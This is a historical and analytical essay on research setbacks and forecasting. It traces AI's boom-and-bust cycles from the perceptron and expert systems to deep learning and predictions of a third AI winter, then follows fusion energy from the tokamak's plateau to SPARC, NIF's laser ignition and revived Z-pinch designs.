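In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logical inference on many processors at once, and eventually converse and translate. The ministry spent about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million, on the project. Other governments feared falling behind. Britain announced the £350 million Alvey programme, which included expert systems, and ARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993.

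The Lisp machine business failed first. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from Sun and others ran Lisp well enough at a much lower price. Symbolics's revenue peaked at about $114 million in 1986, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1993. DARPA, formerly ARPA, cut its AI spending in 1987 under a new head of computing who considered expert systems little more than clever programming. The Fifth Generation engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but few customers wanted them because ordinary chips had improved so quickly. In 1992 the project offered its software free to anyone.

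Expert systems had a different problem, the work of writing and maintaining their rules. XCON grew to about 10,000 rules, and Digital's engineers had to change roughly half of them every year as products changed. Each new rule could also interact with old ones in unforeseen ways. Faster chips made the programs run faster but did not reduce this work. Many firms kept using small expert systems, often under other names, but expert systems were no longer expected to grow into general intelligence.

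### The perceptron and its limits

Neural network research also rose and fell during this history. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine called the perceptron with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. Each intermediate unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. Only the connections to the output units could change, so engineers call the perceptron a single-layer network.

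An output unit multiplies each incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. When the unit gives a wrong answer, the machine adjusts the weights to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights can do the task, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections.

For some simple tasks, no such set exists. Exclusive-or is the standard example. The unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, the unit has to meet four conditions:

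| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is zero or more, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* is greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

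One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then sends −2 to the output unit. If the other weights are 1 and the output unit's threshold is 0.5, a single active input gives the output unit a total of 1, which switches it on. Two active inputs give it 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which leaves it off.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, shows that researchers knew this by 1961. They could set the weights of such a small network by hand, but they had no reliable rule for training a larger one, because they could not tell from the output unit's correct answer what each hidden unit should have done.

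In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert studied machines in which each intermediate unit sees only a small part of the picture. One task they analyzed was parity, which is deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. They proved that a machine can compute parity only if at least one intermediate unit sees every point, so combining local information is not enough.

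They proved a similar limit for deciding whether a figure is in one piece. They took four figures that differ only at their left and right ends, which are too far apart for any one unit to cover both. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces again. For the machine to answer correctly, changing either end alone must raise its total above the threshold. Changing both ends then raises the total even further, so the machine wrongly classifies the last figure as one piece.

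These proofs apply to machines with one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless concluded that neural networks in general were useless. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the simple perceptron had only ever been a first step. He added that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots.

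The book came too late to have caused most of the decline. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to train networks with several layers, then gave up in the mid-1960s. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it", he told Olazaran. He moved to adaptive filters, where the training rule he had developed for single-layer networks worked very well and was later used in most modems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966 and turned to robots programmed with explicit rules. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons but never won the large grants he wanted, and he died in 1971.

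Olazaran, a sociologist, argues that Minsky and Papert's view won because they had stronger allies, including ARPA and the established users of digital computers. In a later article, Olazaran points out that researchers rewrote the official history of the debate after neural networks revived. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert himself compared the popular story to a fairy tale. Olazaran's interviews show that funding and reputation mattered, but also that capable people at several laboratories had looked for a training rule and failed to find one, which gave sponsors a real reason to hesitate. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

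### Backpropagation and the long wait for data

Backpropagation supplied the missing training rule. In a perceptron, a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, because each unit is either fully on or fully off. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly with their total input, so one can calculate how much a small change to any weight would alter the final error.

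The network first processes an example and compares its output with the correct answer. The program then works backwards from the output units and calculates an error signal, δ, for every hidden unit:

δ = (slope of the unit's curve) × (sum, over its outgoing connections, of weight × δ of the receiving unit)

Backpropagation changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the signal that passed through the connection multiplied by the receiving unit's error term, δ. Repeating this over many examples trains all the layers together.

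Paul Werbos described how to apply backpropagation to neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but hardly anyone noticed, partly because so few people were still working on them. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986, and a small network trained with it could learn exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert's proofs remained correct, but their guess about networks with more layers turned out to be wrong, even though backpropagation, unlike Rosenblatt's method, was not guaranteed to find the best weights.

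The revival slowed again in the 1990s. In networks with many layers, the error signals often shrank almost to nothing before they reached the first layers, so those layers barely learned. Training took days or weeks, and most datasets were small. On small datasets, newer methods such as support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two classes of examples, often did as well with less trial and error. Neural networks kept some commercial uses, including the cheque readers, and a few groups continued to improve the networks.

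Two enabling technologies then came from outside the field. Billions of people put photographs and text on the internet, and makers of graphics chips for video games made the chips programmable for other work. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 an annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. An entry's answer for a photograph counted as wrong if the correct category was not among its five best guesses.

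| Year | Winning entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Features designed by people | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Features designed by people | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network | 15.3% |
| 2015 | ResNet, a 152-layer neural network | 3.6% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. They used some additional images, but even without them the error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up in 2012. The design was close to the networks that Yann LeCun had built to read handwriting in the 1980s and 1990s, with a few improvements that made training faster and more reliable. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable weights, roughly a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known network, from 1998.

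So neural networks lacked at least three things in 1969. The first to become widely known was a training rule, in 1986, and it was not enough. Someone who expected rapid success once researchers had that rule would have been about 25 years early.

### The routes that did not return

Machine translation eventually succeeded through methods that ALPAC had not examined. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes how research revived in the 1980s, mostly with more elaborate hand-written rules. The larger change came in the 1990s. Large collections of text became available, according to Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, and programs could then estimate from millions of existing translations which phrases corresponded to each other. Google began replacing this approach with neural networks in 2016.

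Today's language models go further in the same direction. They begin training with no dictionary or grammar and learn by predicting the next word in a text. In a 2018 lecture, quoted in a Fortune (2026) excerpt from the book *The God Test*, Hinton said that it works better to start with "a system that has no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", and that the system ends up with this knowledge without people putting it in.

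Many products still use hand-written rules, and modern AI systems often use conventional software for calculation or search. But nobody has revived the plan of reaching general intelligence by interviewing experts and writing down what they know, and Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation's inference computers never came back. All three had far more funding in 1985 than neural networks did.

### What a forecaster could have concluded in 1974 and 1993

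In 1974 a careful forecaster had little reason to think that artificial intelligence was impossible. Human brains already showed that a physical system could be intelligent. The field was only 18 years old, and Davidson's model, with his central value of 1/300, gives a 94% chance of that many years of failure even if the goal was achievable. The failed predictions were good reason to distrust the people who had made them and to doubt any early date. The limits of computing power also suggested a long wait. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that computers were still millions of times too weak.

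Forecasters should have estimated the prospects of each approach to AI separately. General logical search looked poor, and would continue to, because each gain in computer speed allowed only a little more search. Programs that held detailed knowledge of a narrow subject had a promising few years ahead. Single-layer networks had no chance of solving certain problems.

The 1969 proofs by Minsky and Papert should hardly have changed a forecaster's estimate of whether networks with more layers could work. Minsky and Papert would have found the same limits of the single-layer machine either way, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The failure to find a training rule for deeper networks was better evidence, but it came from a handful of groups over less than a decade. A forecaster could reasonably have thought success unlikely within ten years, but hardly anything known in 1974 justified ruling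 it out for good.

Marvin Denicoff, who also worked at the Office of Naval Research, gave Olazaran a sponsor's view of such cases. He thought that any funded programme makes 80 or 90% of its eventual progress within a few years. Many researchers had told him that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. Most of them were probably wrong, and a sponsor with a fixed budget has good reason to move on. But his rule depends on conditions outside the programme staying the same. Over the next forty years the price of computation fell by a factor of many millions, and neural networks progressed far more after 2012 than in all the years before.

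By 1993 forecasters had better evidence for choosing between expert systems and neural networks. Expert systems mainly required skilled labour, which was not getting cheaper, while neural networks mainly required computation, which was getting cheaper every year, and examples, which someone had to collect. Researchers knew how to train networks with hidden layers, and such networks could already read handwritten postcodes. This evidence supported a bet on neural networks over expert systems for tasks such as reading and speech recognition, provided that computers kept improving. It gave much weaker support to a bet that the same method would one day write software or prove theorems, because nobody knew how much data or computation that would take, and other learning methods were doing just as well on the problems of the time.

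The second collapse was even weaker evidence about the goal than the first. Most of the money lost after 1987 had gone into specialised computers and rule-based products, and their failure mainly showed that customers would not pay for them.

### Forecasts of a third AI winter

After 2012, several people cited these two episodes to argue that a third winter was likely. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed the weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and warned that hype could cause another collapse like the one in the 1970s. In May 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that a winter was well on its way, pointing to delays in self-driving cars and the rapidly growing amount of computation used for each new result. Similar warnings appeared in the press in 2020 and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

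By December 2026 no such winter had come. Some of the criticisms were fair, since self-driving cars took years longer than their makers had promised and language models still make confident mistakes. But most of the forecasts Todd scored were too low, so anyone who expected a stall was even further off. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July.

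Some forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Respondents had expected steep improvement even where their forecasts were accurate.

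People who forecast another AI winter had only two earlier cases to go on, and they focused on the pattern of hype followed by disappointment. They gave too little weight to what caused those winters. In the 1970s, sponsors had few useful products to show for their money, and in the 1980s the products became harder to maintain as they grew. After 2012, larger networks trained on more data kept performing better, and customers paid for the results. Todd based his own forecast on a mechanism of this kind. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computation at the time of use, would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

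In the autumn of 2026 investors lost some confidence. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Investors worried about financing and the return on data-centre spending. Research did not stall in those two months, during which AI systems settled several long-open problems in mathematics.

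Shares can fall while a technology keeps improving, either because it earns less than investors hoped or because they paid too much for the shares. A long fall could still slow research, probably by more than in 1974, because progress now depends on data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. A forecaster would first see companies using less computation for training and experiments, and then slower gains on new tests.

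## The tokamak: fusion's main line and its long plateau

Nuclear fusion has never lost its funding as thoroughly as artificial intelligence did. Physicists and engineers have worked continuously on the tokamak, its leading design, since the 1960s, but the programme still stalled. No tokamak has beaten the mid-1990s record on the field's usual measure of progress.

### The conditions for fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Most planned power plants would burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees Celsius for enough of them to collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei.

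The gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the outside power used to heat the plasma, and breakeven is Q = 1. Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with four fifths of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which carries the rest. The helium nucleus is charged, so a magnetic field can hold it inside the plasma, where its energy becomes heat. At Q = 5 the plasma therefore heats itself as strongly as the outside heaters do, and at Q = 10 twice as strongly. A plasma that needs no outside heating has ignited.

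In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a useful reactor would need. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) go through his reasoning in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. He first compared the heating from fusion with the energy a plasma loses as radiation. Both rise with the square of the density, so their ratio depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million degrees, the plasma always loses more energy as radiation than it gains from fusion.

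A real plasma also leaks heat. Its energy confinement time, τ, is the heat it holds divided by the rate at which heat leaks out. In a steady plasma, heating balances losses:

(n²/4) × R × E × (1/5 + 1/Q) = 3nT/τ + Cn²√T

Here n is the density of nuclei, T the temperature, R a measure of how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature, E the energy per reaction and C a constant. The left side is the heating from helium nuclei and from outside. The right side is the leak plus the radiation. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

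nτ = 3T / [R × E × (1/5 + 1/Q)/4 − C√T].

The right side now depends only on the temperature and the gain. To reach a chosen gain, a plasma must meet the two Lawson criteria, a suitable temperature and a large enough product of density and confinement time. Physicists often multiply temperature, density and confinement time to get the triple product. A tokamak needs a triple product of roughly 10²¹ keV·s/m³ to break even, where one kiloelectronvolt (keV) of temperature is about 11.6 million degrees.

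### How a tokamak holds a plasma

A plasma would cool at once if it touched a solid wall, so a tokamak holds it with magnets. Charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines and do not easily cross them. The particles would stream out of the ends of a straight tube, so designers bend the tube into a ring.

Bending the magnetic field into a ring makes it stronger near the hole in the middle, which causes nuclei and electrons to drift in opposite directions, up and down. The separated charges push the plasma into the outer wall. Soviet physicists solved this by running a large electric current through the plasma itself. The current adds a second magnetic field, so the combined field lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole. A particle following one of these lines spends about as much time in the top half of the ring as in the bottom half, so the drift cancels out.

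A coil in the center of the ring drives the plasma current, but only while the coil's current is changing, so most tokamaks run in pulses. If the plasma current becomes unstable, it can collapse within milliseconds and damage the machine. Stellarators avoid this by twisting the field using only external coils. Even a stable plasma loses heat through turbulence. Heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma, so for decades engineers made progress mainly by building larger tokamaks.

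### Why the triple product can mislead

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the best published results for each type of machine. Among tokamaks, TFTR at Princeton had the highest triple product. JET, a European machine in England, had the highest gain but a much lower triple product.

| | TFTR, record triple product | JET, record gain (1997) |
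|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 43 keV | 28 keV |
| Density (nuclei per m³) | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Confinement time | 0.28 s | 0.51 s |
| Triple product (keV·s/m³) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Heating power | 17 MW | 26 MW |
| Fusion power | 2.8 MW | 16 MW |
| Gain, Q | 0.16 | 0.63 |

Density multiplied by confinement time was almost the same in both machines, so TFTR's lead came from temperature. Density and confinement time are interchangeable in their effect on the gain, but temperature is not interchangeable with either. Between about 10 and 30 keV, a higher triple product should bring a higher gain. Above that range, extra temperature raises the triple product but barely increases the gain. The figures also describe only the centre of the plasma, so they overstate the power produced by a plasma with a small hot core.

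A plasma can also be too cold to ignite despite a high triple product. MagLIF, an American experiment that crushes magnetised fuel, reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10²¹, which looks like breakeven, but its temperature was only 2.6 keV, too low for ignition at any density. Wurzel and Hsu add that some advocates inflate their results by using the pulse length in place of the energy confinement time.

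### The record from 1969 to 2023

The Soviet T-3 tokamak convinced Western physicists in 1969 that the design worked, and other countries soon built their own.

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 1998 | JT-60U | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
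| 2021 | JET | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |

Wurzel and Hsu date the TFTR result to February 1995 in their table and to 1996 in their text. Either way, no tokamak had passed it by the time they published in August 2025.

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, doubling every 20 months on average. It doubled about every 14 months until 1984, but only about every four years from then until 1995. A forecaster who looked only at the average in 1995 would have expected breakeven within a year or so, even though the previous decade's results already showed progress slowing before it stopped.

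Other measures kept improving. JET released 59 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023, both records, with gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Its researchers were practising long pulses for a larger machine, not trying for a record gain. Alcator C-Mod, a small tokamak at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set a record for plasma pressure on its last day of operation, in 2016, according to *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Shankland, 2026).

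### Size, ITER and money

The three largest tokamaks of the 1990s, TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60, all started up between 1982 and 1985. By 1998 physicists had learned most of what they could from them. The obvious next step was a much larger machine, ITER, which is under construction in southern France. Its ring has about twice JET's radius, and its designers expect a confinement time of 3.7 seconds and a gain of 10.

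For about 25 years after JET's record, nobody switched on a tokamak built to reach breakeven. In Davidson's model, those years contain few trials, so the flat record is weak evidence that a larger tokamak would fail. It does show that each attempt had become extremely expensive, which is a drawback of building larger tokamaks.

Politics caused much of ITER's delay. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and engineers finished a first design in 1998. The United States then withdrew, and the remaining partners redesigned the machine to cut its cost by about half. The United States rejoined in 2003, France and Japan argued over the site until 2005, and seven partners signed the agreement in 2006. They planned to start the machine in 2016.

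The delays since 2006 have had more to do with engineering and management. The partners supply most parts themselves instead of paying one builder, and some large parts arrived with the wrong dimensions or developed cracks. ITER now expects to start fusion with deuterium and tritium in 2039. In October 2025, the European Court of Auditors estimated that Europe's share would cost €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*).

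Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of the plasma chamber's nine modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They lowered the seventh into place on 25–26 November 2026, and the last two are due by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

Tight budgets made the wait worse. The United States closed TFTR in 1997, soon after Congress cut fusion spending by about a third. It closed C-Mod in 2016, while its payments to ITER were taking a growing share of the fusion budget.

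### "Always thirty years away"

People have joked for decades that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be. Dina (2026), in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, still describes the field as "forever mocked" for this. The joke has some basis, since in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

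Later forecasts often came with a condition that the joke leaves out. The best-known American one is in the *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), written for the Energy Research and Development Administration, then the government's energy research agency. Its planners estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion from 1978 onwards, in 1978 dollars. The reactor could start between 1993 and 2005, depending on early funding and technical progress, with 1998 as the target in their main example.

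To spend $15 billion by 1998, the government would have had to average about $750 million a year. Congress gave magnetic fusion, the branch that includes tokamaks, a little over $300 million in 1978. The budget peaked in 1984 at about $470 million, or roughly $300 million in 1978 dollars. By 1997 it had fallen to little more than $100 million in 1978 dollars. The planners put the cost of the whole American effort, from its beginning in the 1950s to a demonstration reactor, at about $36 billion in 1990 dollars. By 1990 the government had spent about $11 billion.

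In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a demonstration plant by about 2000, but never provided the money. Oil prices then fell, and the government lowered its goal. The Office of Energy Research (1985), which ran the programme, planned for fusion as "a future energy option". An advisory board, ERAB (1986), noted that the government's plan did not explicitly include a prototype plant.

A missed date therefore proves little here. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the 1976 planners understood the problem. With full funding, a sound plan might have had a 70% chance of producing a reactor by 1998, and a hopelessly optimistic one a 5% chance. The probability of a miss would then have been 30% for the sound plan and 95% for the optimistic one, a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of hopeless optimism. With less than half the money, the chances of success might have been 2% and zero.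 The likelihood ratio for a miss would then be 100/98, or about 1.02, so a miss should barely change the forecaster's view.

TFTR is better evidence that the planners were too optimistic. The government did pay for this machine, which its designers began in the 1970s to reach breakeven, but its best gain was 0.28. One reason was that plasmas leak heat faster when they are heated harder, which physicists found in the early 1980s. In 1982 a German team discovered H-mode, a state in which a strongly heated plasma suddenly holds its heat much better. H-mode recovered part of the loss, but physicists could not reliably predict how much heating would trigger it. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a Swiss team did not publish a model that does so until 2026.

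The technical problem was therefore harder than the planners had thought, and the slowdown after 1984 began while the three big machines were running and well funded. American budgets leave out what Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union spent. With more money, researchers would have found the difficulties sooner and built a larger machine to overcome them, but a working reactor in 1998 still looks unlikely. The missed date and TFTR's shortfall are weak evidence that fusion power is impossible.

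A forecast that stays at thirty years can be reasonable. Someone who gives fusion a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year will always put even odds on its arriving within the next thirty years. But keeping that chance constant is reasonable only if years of failure carry no information. Under Davidson's model, a forecaster who started with a median wait of thirty years should, after thirty years of full effort without success, have a median wait of sixty more years, unless better evidence has arrived.

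### Stronger magnets

Engineers can raise the triple product with a stronger magnetic field instead of a larger machine. The magnetic field exerts a pressure proportional to the square of its strength, B, and the plasma can reach only a few per cent of this pressure before it becomes unstable. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the square of the plasma's pressure. If the plasma stays at the same fraction of the magnetic pressure, doubling the field quadruples the plasma's pressure and multiplies the power density by 16:

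power density ∝ (plasma pressure)² ∝ (B²)² = B⁴

The magnetic field at the centre of ITER's plasma will be 5.3 tesla. SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is designed for 12.2 tesla, about 2.3 times as much. Fusion power density rises with the fourth power of the field, so SPARC's would be about 28 times ITER's if both plasmas ran at the same fraction of the magnetic pressure. SPARC's designers plan to use a smaller fraction, which reduces the difference. They expect 50–100 megawatts from about 20 cubic metres of plasma, and ITER's designers expect 500 megawatts from about 830 cubic metres, so SPARC would have roughly four to eight times ITER's power density.

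Fusion engineers knew about this advantage long before they could use it in a power plant. C-Mod had strong copper magnets, but copper heats up so quickly that they could run for only a few seconds. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but those used in ITER stop superconducting if the field is too strong. In 1986 and 1987 physicists discovered materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures and also tolerate much stronger fields. They are brittle ceramics, and manufacturers took about two decades to start selling them as long, flexible tapes, at first mainly for power cables and other electrical equipment.

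In September 2021 MIT and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded by former MIT researchers, tested a large prototype coil made from this tape. It reached 20 tesla, the field expected at SPARC's coils. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's own account, says the magnets had been the main worry of the experts who reviewed the design. It also reports that the company has since tested 13 of the finished coils for SPARC's ring and found them almost identical. A forecaster should have substantially raised their estimate of the chance of a compact tokamak after the 2021 test, because the test could easily have failed and it settled a specific doubt.

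Investors responded with $1.8 billion for Commonwealth Fusion Systems within months. By August 2026 the company had raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the money fusion companies had ever raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). The industry raised a record $4.5 billion in a year, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026).

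SPARC has not run yet. Its builders called it "about 80% complete" in August 2026 (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*) and were still working on it on 30 September. The company once planned to start it in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu now list 2027 for its first results. The company predicts a gain above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of its design and still pass breakeven. This prediction relies on simulations and on measurements from older tokamaks, none of which had a plasma that mostly heated itself.

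### Net energy from lasers

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California reached breakeven first, without a tokamak. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a tiny fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the fuel inside. The fuel burns in about a tenth of a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart, so nothing needs to hold it in place.

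| Date | Laser energy | Fusion energy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 1.8 MJ | 0.014 MJ | 0.01 |
| October 2019 | 1.9 MJ | 0.053 MJ | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 MJ | 0.17 MJ | 0.09 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 MJ | 1.3 MJ | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 MJ | 3.1 MJ | 1.5 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.13 |

NIF's managers had promised ignition by 2012, but in 2019 its gain was still about 3%. Less than two years later, it was more than twenty times as high. Small improvements in the capsules and the laser pulse had made the fuel hot enough that helium nuclei from fusion heated more of it, which caused more fusion. A long flat record is a poor guide to the next few attempts near such a threshold. The triple product was also a poor guide, since it fell slightly in NIF's best shots because the burning fuel blew itself apart sooner.

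In August 2026 NIF was still the only machine to have passed breakeven, as Shankland notes. Its success is direct evidence about laser fusion but only slight evidence about the tokamak, which has to hold a much thinner plasma for billions of times longer. Breakeven here is measured against only the laser light that reaches the target. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so even the record shot released about 3% as much energy as they drew.

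### From breakeven to a power plant

A fusion power plant needs much more than a gain above 1:

- **Higher gain.** Suppose a tokamak plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity, and half of the electricity sent to its heaters reaches the plasma. At Q = 4 the heaters use everything the plant generates, at Q = 10 they use 45%, and at Q = 20 they use 24%. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants need a gain of at least about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers, which waste more electricity.
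- **Fuel.** Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant with a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a blanket of lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Nobody has run a complete blanket on a fusion reactor. In November 2026 the British government's fusion agency was still looking for a company to develop one, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026).
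- **Materials.** The neutrons carry about seven times as much energy as typical neutrons from uranium fission. They make metal brittle and radioactive, so operators will have to replace the inner wall regularly, using robots.
- **Continuous running.** JET's record pulses lasted about five seconds. A tokamak plant has to run for hours or longer, remove intense heat from its exhaust and avoid sudden collapses of the current. A laser plant has to fire several times a second, while NIF fires about once a day.
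- **Cost.** Customers will buy fusion power only if the plant is reliable and can compete with other sources of electricity.

If SPARC works as designed, it will largely answer the question about gain but hardly any of the others. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to supply electricity from its first plant, ARC, in the early 2030s. The European Commission is more cautious. According to Feore, it wants the rules and financing for commercial plants in place by 2034 and has set no date for generating electricity.

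Plasma performance may not decide which fusion design is built first. Wurzel and Hsu point out that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with weaker results than the tokamak's because they expect plants based on them to be cheaper and easier for the public to accept.

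## Fusion designs that were dropped and taken up again

In the 1950s and 1960s physicists tried several ways of confining a plasma, and most governments then put the bulk of their fusion money into the tokamak. The Z-pinch, the stellarator, the magnetic mirror and the field-reversed configuration were neglected but have since attracted new funding. All four still have much weaker results than the tokamak. A forecaster has to judge how much of that gap is due to the designs themselves and how much is due to decades of neglect.

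### The Z-pinch

A Z-pinch drives a large electric current through the plasma. The current produces a magnetic field that circles the plasma and squeezes it inward, so the machine can be small and needs few external magnets.

British physicists built ZETA, the best-known early pinch, as a ring three metres across. In January 1958 they announced that it had heated deuterium to 5 million degrees and was producing neutrons. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot plasma, and suggested that fusion power was about twenty years away. Neutrons from a uniformly hot plasma have the same average energy in every direction, but ZETA's had more energy in one direction along the current, because they came from a small number of nuclei that instabilities had accelerated. The laboratory withdrew its claim in May. Wurzel and Hsu put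 ZETA's temperature in 1957 at 0.09 keV, or about 1 million degrees.

Pinches become unstable easily. Where the plasma column narrows slightly, the magnetic field around it gets stronger and squeezes it further. Where it bends, the field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and push the column further out. A column a few millimetres wide can break up in less than a tenth of a microsecond. ZETA's designers added a second field along the ring to stiffen the plasma, but the instabilities continued, and by the late 1960s most pinch researchers had moved to other designs.

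In 1995 Uri Shumlak and Charles Hartman calculated that a pinch would stay straight if the plasma flowed along it at different speeds at different distances from the centre. The layers slide past each other and smear out a kink before it can grow. Their condition was

dv/dr > 0.1 × k × V.

Here v is the flow speed, r is the distance from the centre, k is 2π divided by the length of the kink, and V is the speed at which magnetic disturbances travel through the plasma.

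Shumlak's group tested the idea at the University of Washington and in 2017 helped found the company Zap Energy. In its FuZE machine, a straight pinch produced neutrons for about five microseconds, far longer than an unstable column would last. The researchers also compared the neutrons' energies in different directions. The same check had disproved the claim about ZETA, but the FuZE results were consistent with a hot plasma.

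The group's triple product rose from 3.3 × 10¹⁵ keV·s/m³ in 2003 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. The 2022 figure is partly inferred. Zap measured the electron temperature, and Wurzel and Hsu assumed that the nuclei were equally hot. They also assumed that the confinement time was the roughly one microsecond that plasma takes to flow through the column, an assumption they want studied further. In November 2025, before publishing the measurements, Zap announced that a newer machine, FuZE-3, had reached a pressure of 1.6 gigapascals, about four times what the 2022 figures imply. Pressure alone does not show how long the plasma kept its heat.

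### The stellarator

Lyman Spitzer of Princeton proposed the stellarator in 1951. Its external coils alone twist the magnetic field, so it needs no current in the plasma and can run continuously.

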